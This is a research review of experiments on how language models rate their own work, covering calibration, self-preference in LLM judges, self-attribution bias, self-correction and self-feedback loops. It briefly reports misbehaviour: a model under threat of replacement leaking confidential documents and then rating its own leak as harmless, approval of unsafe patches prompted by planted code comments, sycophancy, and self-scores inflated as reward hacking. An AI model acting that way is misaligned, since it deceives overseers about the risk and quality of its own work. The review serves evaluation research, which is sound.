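In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in each of 20 subjects, such as anatomy and formal logic. The nine models that answered more than 90% correctly all underrated themselves on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro underrated itself the most, with an estimate 68 points below its actual accuracy of 93%. Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 61% correctly, overrated itself by 25 points. Language models are therefore not always overconfident, and a correction worked out on hard coding tasks could make their ratings of easier work less accurate.

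LADDER mainly tested whether models can learn about their own abilities from users who are often wrong. Each model completed 50 sessions of 50 questions. After every answer, a simulated user responded in ordinary language. The user was instructed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones in its three subjects of expertise. In other subjects, it might accept a wrong answer or express uncertainty. After each session, the researchers compared several ways of estimating the model's accuracy in each subject.

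| Average error in the estimates | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming 50% in every subject | 43 points | 42 points | 26 points |
| The model's estimate without any history | 14 points | 26 points | 33 points |
| The model's estimate after reading the session | 16 points | 29 points | 27 points |
| One average of the user feedback, for all subjects | 20 points | 22 points | 29 points |

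Fifteen of the 18 models made less accurate estimates after reading the session than without it. Every model repeated its true accuracies exactly when given them, so the problem was not an inability to report figures. Some models can sum up a record of their work very well, but only if the record is accurate. When Yin and colleagues gave three models a fixed history with correct verdicts on every answer, GPT-5.5's estimates were off by about 1 point on average. When 30% of the verdicts were wrong, its error rose to 28 points.

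Missing responses distorted the estimates more than wrong ones did. When the researchers pooled each model's sessions and counted the positive responses, the estimates were off by 15 points on average across the models. Correcting every wrong response reduced this to 11 points, and supplying the missing ones removed the rest. This gives anyone who relies on user feedback a reason to worry about the users who don't respond, though simulated users may not be silent about the same things as real ones.

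A method can have a low average error even if it can't distinguish a model's strong subjects from its weak ones. The single average in the last row makes no such distinction, yet for 14 of the 18 models it beat the statistical methods that estimated each subject separately. Yin and colleagues also tested agents that could use tools, using the first four questions in each subject to predict results on the next four. Subject-by-subject records predicted results better than one overall average in only two of six set-ups.

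### Knowledge of the task or of oneself

A model may rate its successes higher than its failures only because it can recognise hard tasks. *Blind Spots* and Barkan and colleagues' first experiment compare ratings across different tasks, so their results can't distinguish this ability from self-knowledge. Researchers can separate the two by having an agent try the same task several times and checking whether it rates its failed attempts lower.

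*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports how well small Qwen2.5 agents' confidence separated successful from failed attempts at simulated household tasks, both across tasks and within a task. Before any training to improve the ratings, the agents' step-by-step confidence had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 across tasks, but only about 0.65 within a task. Counting the steps in an attempt did better, at 0.68 to 0.75, presumably because long attempts have often gone wrong. A loop that decides which of several attempts at a task to keep needs ratings that are accurate within that task, and a good score across tasks doesn't guarantee this.

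Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested how well models can answer questions about their own behaviour in general, not just their success. They call this ability self-modelling. They asked, for example, how likely the model was to get an answer right, whether a change to the prompt would alter its answer, and how often its code would use a certain function. They then checked its predictions by running it repeatedly. In one example, GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading remark added to an arithmetic problem would not change its answer, but the remark changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten runs. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 saw the correct answer to a question and gave itself a 60% chance of choosing it, but chose a different answer in all five runs.

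Raw accuracy on such questions can mislead. If a model changes its answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" scores 95% without knowing anything about the particular case. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of the best fixed guess, giving a scale on which 0 means no better than that guess and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models averaged 0.147. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of three smaller models, but it didn't clearly give them knowledge of themselves that other models couldn't gain. When the researchers trained Llama and Qwen models to predict each other's behaviour, Qwen predicted Llama's better than Llama did. Another pair of models did have an advantage at predicting themselves on one kind of question.

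Blandfort and Pawar (2026) centred their experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* on the comparison with an outsider. They measured how nine models behaved in nine sets of tests, running three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. The tests covered behaviours such as giving way to a user's pushback, lying under pressure and answering questions correctly. Each model then predicted how its own behaviour would vary across situations. They scored the predictions by their correlation with what the model did, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

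When given only a description of the situation, the models made predictions of their own behaviour that had a correlation of 0.04. This rose to 0.19 when they also saw their own measured behaviour in other situations, and to 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 made the predictions from the same record as an outside analyst. The difference of about 0.10 between the last two has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.19, so it is probably real but could be small. Claude Sonnet 4 may also have been a better analyst than the smaller models it was compared with. That explanation is less complete, though, because the models were no better at predicting themselves from their own record than at predicting another model from that model's record.

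Blandfort and Pawar also showed models the exact test questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about themselves. These predictions fitted the model's behaviour at least as well as its predictions about itself. Given only a description, a model put its own rate of harmful behaviour 15 points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. The researchers added this last analysis after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated.

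Most of these tests concern conduct rather than the quality of work. On the questions with right and wrong answers, the models were mostly weak in the same subjects, so there was little to learn that was specific to any one model. The average of the other models' actual results correlated at 0.83 with a model's accuracy by subject, while the model's own predictions, made from the exact questions, correlated at 0.43. A developer who wants to know where a model will fail may learn more from its predecessors' test results than from asking it.

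Agents' estimates of how long they worked also seem to depend on the transcript. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. Replaying the transcript barely changed the estimates, but removing the clues about time from it increased GPT-6 Astra's typical error 2.5-fold. Before starting a task, the agents mostly overestimated how long it would take, so their errors don't always make them look better than they are.

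### When a decision depends on the rating

Nearly all of these experiments only compare the ratings with the outcomes, so they can't show whether acting on the ratings helps. Kaddour and colleagues propose routing work by such ratings but didn't run a system that does so. Cuadron and Gupta let agents try to repair failed work, but a message based on the hidden tests prompted the repair, not the agent's own assessment.

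Barkan and colleagues came closest to testing a decision by offering models nine contracts in a row, each for a short coding task. A model that accepted gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and it learned the result before the next offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them, which meant accepting everything would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

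The models' choices were broadly sensible given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions after repeated failures and roughly broke even throughout. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, which means it had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do.

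Caution alone can raise earnings because the ratings already contained some information. Suppose a model accepts only the half of the contracts it rates highest and succeeds on 60% of them. It then earns 10 cents per offer, whereas accepting everything would have earned nothing. Even a weak ability to tell likely successes from likely failures can therefore be useful once the model is no longer too overconfident to decline contracts, at least when declining costs nothing. In this experiment, though, the correction came from truthful feedback after each attempt on whether the code had worked.

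Zeng and colleagues made two preliminary attempts to use models' accounts of their own behaviour, one to improve prompts and the other to help auditors provoke misconduct. The accounts sometimes contained useful ideas to try, but the benefits were small and varied with the setting.

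## Experiments on whether models favour their own work

The raters in the previous section overrated much of the work they saw, but they didn't necessarily favour their own. Kaddour and colleagues tested for such favouritism on a small sample (n = 25). GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each estimated the chance that its own patches and the other's would succeed.

| Rater | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches |
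|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

All four averages are far above the models' success rates in the main experiment, so both models overrated both sets of patches. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but most of that gap probably comes from differences in the patches, because Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 19 points higher than its own. The remaining 4 points are too few to be evidence of self-preference in a sample this small.

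The table can't reveal self-attribution bias, because the raters saw every patch as someone else's work.

Overrating, self-preference and self-attribution bias each need a different test. Researchers measure overrating by comparing ratings with a check of the outcome. To test for self-preference, they have to account for how good each piece of work is and how generous each rater is. To test for self-attribution bias, they must keep the work and the rater the same and change how the conversation presents the work. Self-preference can distort a loop that chooses between the work of several models, while self-attribution bias can distort a loop that asks an agent about what it has just done, even when there is no other work to compare.

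### Recognition and familiarity

Early evidence of self-preference came from news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more strongly. This suggested that models favour their own work because they recognise it, although some feature of the text could cause both the recognition and the preference.

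The main rival explanation is that judges give higher marks to text that is predictable to them, as a model's own text usually is. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, credit this idea to Wataoka and colleagues. If so, a judge could favour its own text without recognising it, and it should also favour other models that write the same way. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, and one of those studies found this after adjusting for quality.

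### Better work or biased judging

A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by collecting separate "gold" judgments of each answer and measuring bias as the difference between a judge's score for its own answer and the gold score. This stops a judge from looking biased just because it writes well. But the difference can also come from poor judgment, since a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will give bad answers high scores whoever wrote them.

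Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for judges that vote for inferior answers regardless of who wrote them. They took cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a competitor's and recorded how likely the judge was to vote for it. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured that likelihood again. They counted only the difference between the two likelihoods as self-preference. They reran four earlier experiments this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all, and about 10% of the original effect remained on average.

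The news summaries were among the experiments they reran, and there the effect reversed. On one set, GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries a 49% chance of winning, about 18 points less than it gave other models' worse summaries. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so this relies on another model's opinion.)

The average combines results that varied with model size, however. On multiple-choice exam questions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model was 3 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, and the difference rose with each larger model, to 19 points for the largest. Each figure is based on 50 to 173 questions. Roytburg and colleagues got similar though noisier results when they kept only cases where both models had given the same wrong answer. Some of the preference therefore seems to be favouritism, not just a model repeating its own mistake when it judges,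 and it may grow as models improve.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. They measured bias by how much higher a model ranked its own answer than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most, by 2.94 places, and Qwen3.8-27B least, by 0.32.

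Answer quality can't explain these gaps, since every judge ranked the same answer. But the measure is a poor guide to which judge is the most biased, because it can't record much bias for a model whose answers already rank near the top. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, yet its bias was only 0.97 places. The other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, so its bias could hardly have been more than one place.

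It also doesn't distinguish favouritism from a difference in standards. A model that values thorough answers will probably write thorough answers and rank them highly, whoever wrote them. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by doctors, so we don't know whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the other judges ranked its answers more accurately. Removing the marking criteria left the average gap almost unchanged, at 1.26 places.

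Chae and colleagues tried to remove the influence of writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences, then rated the sets, including their own, without being told which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher scores on average. The overall effect disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. With those two included, one analysis found a small self-preference and another found no significant effect but large differences between judges.

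The results of the medical and story experiments are compatible if judges mainly favour a way of writing. In the story experiment, a simple classifier could identify the source from the choice of story elements half the time, compared with 10% by chance, but the wording was the same for every model. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

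### The same action in two places

The most direct evidence on self-attribution bias comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports results for ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although it lists eleven. A model wrote a patch or took an action, and then a model rated it from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the "previous turn" condition, it appeared as the rater's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model did the work and rated it in a single reply.

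The correctness experiment used software repair tasks from SWE-bench that a weaker model had failed, and ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. When the models rated their own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The ratings therefore put a working patch below a broken one about 1% of the time in a new conversation and 11% of the time in the same turn. Ratings rose most for broken patches, which a review needs to catch.

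The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that Kaddour and colleagues' raters were newer models and did little better than chance on finished patches. The two experiments used different patches, and Khullar and colleagues' were presumably much easier to judge, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

The AUROC also fell only when models rated their own work. When the raters judged code by another model, it stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented the code as theirs. Khullar and colleagues give two accounts of who did the rating here. In one, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's, while in the other, Claude Sonnet 4 is the rater throughout. If the rater did change, this comparison can't isolate the effect of authorship. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 doesn't have this problem, because both figures come from ratings of a model's own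 patches, presented in different ways.

A better-controlled comparison by Khullar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had models rate their own patches and one another's, and ratings were inflated mainly when a model rated its own. If presenting code as an earlier reply made every rater more lenient, ratings would have been inflated no matter which model wrote the patch. In these coding tasks, the bias seems to occur only when the conversation presents the work as the rater's own and the rater actually produced it.

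In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from the project's maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices such as running system commands insecurely. They kept only the patches that followed this advice and asked whether each should be approved. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times more likely. An agent that reviews its own changes before merging them works under similar conditions.

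In the computer-use tests, an AI assistant handled company email while under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 in a new conversation but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. The opposite reversal also occurred, but it was five to ten times less common. The results exclude cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action.

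The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently change the bias. This experiment covered one model in one setting, so other models might respond differently.

The bias isn't universal either. When the researchers presented essays as the models' own, though the models had not written them, only three of the ten models rated them as less harmful on average. Gemma 3 27B rated them 2.4 points more harmful. The tasks were also short, whereas an agent that has worked for hours may no longer be able to see much of its early work when someone asks about it.

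### Saying who did the work

Khullar and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the rater who wrote the code. They left insecure patches in the user's message and either told the rater that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. A model's average ratings in these conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. The researchers conclude that stating authorship doesn't by itself produce the bias.

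Chae and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They matched sets of story elements that a judge had scored about equally, then labelled each set as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale with the first label than with the second. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, and whether the label was true made no significant difference. Six judges both raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's.

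These results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Chae and colleagues' effect of 0.43 is about 7% of their scale's range, and Khullar and colleagues' spread of half a point is 5% of theirs. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, the self-label raised the overall score by only 0.2 on a 10-point scale and lowered the feasibility score. Stating authorship probably has a small effect that is easier to detect when there is no clear right answer, as with story ideas. This effect is much smaller than the largest shifts from asking a model about its own earlier reply.

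Naming the models doesn't necessarily have the same effect. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each medical answer with the name of the model that wrote it, self-preference fell by 0.09 places. A judge can use these labels to identify its own answers only if it can recognise its own name.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model can also fail to notice its own errors before anyone asks. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained the wrong answer and the model replied to it. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, and the model could carry on writing or stop. The self-correction blind spot is the share of the corrections a model makes for the user that it loses when the error is in its own reply:

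1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% when the user made the error to 28% when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The errors ranged from slips in simple sums to faults in long mathematical solutions.

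Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common collections of example conversations, a typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

The two conditions differ in more than whose mistake it was. A user's message calls for a reply, while a model that has just finished its answer has no particular reason to continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two factors. The success of "Wait" suggests that much of the difference comes from whether anything prompts the model to look again, and a review question also does that. The blind spot is therefore stronger evidence that models rarely check their work unasked than that they judge it leniently when asked.

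The planted errors also overstate how much a second look can help, because many were mistakes the model would not have made itself. Tsui separately took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Moving work into a new conversation can remove a bias without giving the model knowledge it lacks.

### When the user pushes back

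The person asking can also influence the answer. When challenged, a model may drop a correct answer because the user seems unhappy with it, which is sycophancy, or it may find a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both by asking four small open models multiple-choice questions and challenging every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models then wrote a reply with a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) before giving a final answer.

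| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, science | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

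The losses for Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2 were not statistically significant. When allowed longer replies, both Qwen models corrected far more of their wrong answers, while the share of right answers they dropped changed much less. A test that counted only dropped right answers would have left out most of the benefit.

The corrections can't all be luck. Even a model that dropped every wrong answer and picked at random from the other three options would correct only 33% of its mistakes, and both Qwen models did better than that with long replies.

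The effect of the challenge itself is less clear. The models had to give their first answer without any reasoning, so the long reply was their first chance to work through the question. Lee didn't include a neutral follow-up, such as a request to explain the answer, which might have produced the same corrections while turning fewer right answers into wrong ones.

Lee also gives a rule for when pushing back on every answer pays off. If a model starts with accuracy a, corrects a share c of its wrong answers and drops a share k of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

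(1 − a)c − ak.

This is positive when c/k is greater than a/(1 − a), the odds that the first answer was right. Qwen3-4B got 66% of the general questions right at first, odds of 1.9 to 1. With long replies it corrected wrong answers at 3.2 times the rate at which it dropped right ones, so its accuracy rose. OLMo-2 started with odds of 3.3 to 1 on the science questions, but its ratio was only 2.9, so its accuracy fell. A model that is right 90% of the time would need a ratio of more than 9 to improve, so challenging every answer becomes riskier as models get better.

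An apology is poor evidence that a model has changed its answer. When OLMo-2 had room for long replies to the general questions, it opened 80% of them by conceding to the user but dropped only 19.7% of its right answers. High confidence only partly protected right answers. Even with room for a long reply, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

It is also hard to remove the sycophancy and keep the corrections. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect when replies were short. Directly changing the model's internal activity stopped it from dropping any right answers, but its correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee ran that test without letting the model reason, so the trade-off may be less severe with longer replies.

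Lee's experiment covers models of up to 8 billion parameters and one form of challenge. It measures whether models change their answers, not their self-ratings, and the user never hints at a score they hope to hear. The closest evidence on hints may be the bug-finding instruction from the previous section, which implies that there are faults to find. GPT-5.2-Codex's ratings dropped almost uniformly, as they would if the model were following the questioner's expectations.

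### Designing the review question

These results suggest that it is better to ask for a rating of finished work in a new conversation, with the task and the work in the user's message. This takes more computation than a follow-up question because the model has to process everything again, but the worst failures Khullar and colleagues found came from asking in the original conversation. For questions about conduct, such as whether the agent broke a rule, the new conversation also needs to include the record of what the agent did, since the finished work may not show it.

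The question put to the model should not say who wrote the work. "Is your patch correct?" has little advantage over "Is this patch correct?", and Chae and colleagues' results with labels suggest that "your" could raise the rating slightly. Leaving out names isn't enough when a loop compares work by different models, because Ansari and colleagues found strong self-preference even without them. A judge from another model family is safer than one from the same family as a competitor, and a panel from several families is better still.

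Developers should test the question on work the rater itself produced. Khullar and colleagues' raters would have scored an AUROC of 0.99 under every presentation on a standard set of other people's patches, which would have hidden the problem.

The question should not reveal which answer the person asking wants, and the model should be able to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. If a developer challenges only the high ratings, the model will lower some of them because it was challenged, and the revised ratings will partly reflect the developer's suspicions. A developer who always asks which specific requirement the work fails to meet can check the model's answer.

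To question a model along these lines about the Open Library patch, a developer would show it the task and the patch without naming an author, ask which requirements the patch might miss and where, and then ask for the probability that the patch passes the hidden tests. No experiment here tested this whole combination, so the developer would still have to compare the answers with real outcomes.

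## Experiments that feed the review back as text

The simplest way to act on a review is to show it to the model, so that it can revise the same work or use the review as a note for later tasks. The model's weights don't change. Researchers have disagreed about whether this works when the model reviews itself. Much of the disagreement arises because some experiments used information from outside the model to identify which attempts were wrong, and others didn't.

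### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model as writer, critic and editor:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The same model reads the task and the answer and writes feedback. Its prompt includes examples of feedback that names a specific fault and a way to fix it, such as replacing a slow loop with a formula.
3. The model rewrites the answer with all the earlier versions and feedback in view.
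4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to four rounds, or until the feedback contains a signal to stop. The last version becomes the answer.

GPT-4's results show how much the benefit depends on the task.

| Task | Measure | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Share of votes won | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Sentences using 20–30 given words | Words covered | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Faster code | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
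| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The dialogue figures add up to 100% because they come from head-to-head votes between the original and revised replies. The revised replies won about three in four comparisons, which isn't the same as a 49-point rise in quality. The paper's average gain of about 20 points combines votes like these with measures such as the share of problems solved.

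Most of the improvement came in the first round. Averaged over three models, word coverage rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one round and 49.7% after three. Specific feedback mattered more on some tasks than others. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with none. For making code faster, the scores were 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8% respectively.

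Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had an agent start over instead of editing its work:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator marks the attempt as a success or a failure.
3. After a failure, a model reads the attempt and the verdict and writes a reflection on which step went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The agent tries again with its last few reflections in view, usually one to three. This continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries.

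The agent solved 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, over 12 trials. An agent that restarted failed tasks without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven trials. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, an agent given the relevant passages still got 39% wrong, and reflection raised its accuracy by 14 points. Showing the agent its previous attempt also helped, but adding the reflection raised accuracy by another 8 points.

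### Which answers were wrong

As Shinn and colleagues write, the agent corrected its mistakes on these questions without access to the right answers, but the loop around it compared each answer with the known one and retried only the failures. The household tasks are a middle case. In the run that solved 130, a simple rule triggered a reflection when the agent had taken more than 30 actions or kept repeating one action and getting the same response. This rule needs no answer key and doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

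Renze and Guven showed their models the correct answer while the models wrote their reflections, and a program redacted it from them before the retry. GPT-4 scored 78.6% at first, 82.7% when told only that it had been wrong, 84.0% with its own general advice, and 92.5% with its own worked solution. General advice could carry over to a new question, but it added only 1.3 points over telling the model it had been wrong. The big gain came from the worked solutions, which Renze and Guven acknowledge leak information about the answer indirectly.

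GPT-4 corrected 19% of its mistakes when told only that it was wrong, less than the 33% expected from guessing among the three remaining options on a four-option question.

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on math problems without an answer key, and none of their three models gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, but it had solved only 75%, so it must have missed at least three-quarters of its errors. The gains were 5 points or more when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

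*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) focused on this issue and found that models' accuracy could fall when they revised their reasoning without outside feedback. This is compatible with the successes above, since a loop that uses an answer key never changes a right answer to a wrong one. By Lee's rule, a model that starts at 92.9% accuracy, as GPT-4 did in mathematics, can improve without a key only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 13 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones.

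The wording of the feedback prompt can also give the model outside help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reran Self-Refine with generic prompts, on the grounds that task-specific ones can artificially inflate performance. This is a fair precaution when testing what a model can find unaided. But a user who wants a more cheerful text will normally say so, and using that instruction in the loop isn't artificial. Self-Refine's results are good evidence that models can revise towards a stated aim, but not that they can find their own reasoning errors.

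Newer agents can sometimes do better when they stop to report difficulties, even if they get no feedback. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, added one instruction telling an agent to stop and report when it met difficulties. A script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice. Across four settings of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. On practical command-line tasks, the changes were small and went in both directions. The agents also used more computation, so the gain may come from working longer and not from making better use of their reports.

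### When only the score improves

A loop can also mislead the people running it if they measure progress by the model's own score. Two 2024 studies, by Jane Pan and others and by Wenda Xu and others, found that repeated self-revision could raise a model's score for its own work without improving the work's quality as others judged it. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of reward hacking. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) cites the growth of self-bias under revision as a concern for its system, in which the same model runs the agent and judges its work.

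The bias can grow even if the judge never changes. Suppose a model's score is the sum of real quality and a surface polish that other readers don't value, and the loop keeps a revision only if it raises the score. At first there are easy faults to fix, so a typical revision adds one point of quality and one of polish. Once those faults are gone, only revisions that add polish still raise the score, so it keeps rising while quality stays the same.

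A developer therefore can't use the model's score to decide when to stop revising. Someone has to check a sample of versions from each round by other means, as Madaan and colleagues did with human votes and automatic measures. They ran at most four rounds, so their results provide little evidence about what happens after ten or twenty.

### ReasoningBank

Unlike a revision loop, which affects one piece of work, a stored lesson can affect every similar task that follows. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a loop in which an agent stores such lessons without being told whether it succeeded.

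When a task arrives, the system searches the store for the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. After the agent attempts the task, a model judge reads the request and the record of the attempt and labels it a success or a failure. The model then writes down strategies that seem to have worked if the label is success, or pitfalls to avoid if it is failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. The system adds the new lessons to the store.

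The lessons are meant to be general enough to reuse. One lesson, about finding a user's information on a website, began as advice to look for navigation links. It later became advice to use the available search filters and check the results against the task's requirements.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. The two Gemini models also improved by 3 to 5 points on SWE-bench Verified.

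These gains came despite a mediocre judge. On the shopping tasks in WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 72.7% of attempts correctly. Labelling every attempt a failure would have been right about half the time, since the agent with lessons succeeded on 49.7% of them. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges with accuracies from 50% to 100% by randomly flipping the true results at different rates. The agent did best with perfect labels, but its success rate was similar for judge accuracies anywhere between 70% and 90%.

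Lessons from failures helped too. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without lessons, 46.5% with lessons from supposed successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failures gained only about six tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Two older systems gained little or nothing from failures. Synapse, which stored past attempts, went from 40.6% to 41.7%, and Agent Workflow Memory, which stored routines taken from past attempts, fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. A failed attempt is useful as a warning, but an agent may copy it if it is given as an example.

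The evidence is less clear that writing lessons works better than keeping the record of earlier attempts. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) note that plain histories of those attempts did better overall than dedicated memory systems on CL-Bench, a test of learning across related tasks. In their own experiment, they mixed several kinds of task into one stream. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.168 with one shared history, 0.387 when a model sorted the histories by kind of task, and 0.464 when the sorting model could also choose other forms of memory, including ReasoningBank. For all four models they tested, most of the gain came from keeping unrelated experience separate.

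### Wrong lessons with high scores

Random label errors probably do less harm than the errors a model judge makes. A random flip is as likely to affect an obvious failure as a convincing one, but a model judge makes more of its mistakes on failures that look like successes, such as the broken Open Library patch.

Asadolahi and colleagues analyse this problem in agents that store each attempt with a score. They define a stored attempt's inflation as its score minus its true value. Wrong attempts tend to have positive inflation, and a high score can increase their influence.

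First, the agent may retrieve high-scoring attempts more often. Suppose it chooses between stored attempts with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the score and T controls how strongly scores affect the choice. If T is 0.5 and the store holds one correct attempt with a score of 1 and one wrong attempt with a score of 0, the agent retrieves the wrong one 12% of the time. If the judge instead gives the wrong attempt a score of 0.8, the agent retrieves it 40% of the time.

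Second, the agent may rely more on a retrieved attempt if it has a high score. This can happen even if the search selects attempts only by similarity, because the agent still sees the score. It may then repeat the mistake, score the new attempt just as leniently and store that as well.

Asadolahi and colleagues prove that having a second checker score the stored attempts corrects the original inflation only if that checker tracks the truth and its errors are unrelated to the inflation. In the sets of stored attempts they studied, stronger models, models from other families and panels of judges were not independent enough. Errors from running the code or looking up a fact are more likely to be independent.

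Asadolahi and colleagues tested a correction on BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. The agent got 52.4% right without memory, 54.0% with memory it had scored itself, and 56.9% after a method that used no answer key had lowered the inflated scores. Self-scored memory therefore gave only about a third of the gain that corrected memory did. They see no contradiction with ReasoningBank, since self-scoring can help when answers that look right are right often enough.

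### Agentic Context Engineering with and without labels

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) stores lessons in a playbook, a list of short entries that the agent reads before each task. One model role reflects on what happened, and another makes small edits to the list. Small edits reduce the risk of context collapse, in which repeatedly rewriting the whole text loses useful detail.

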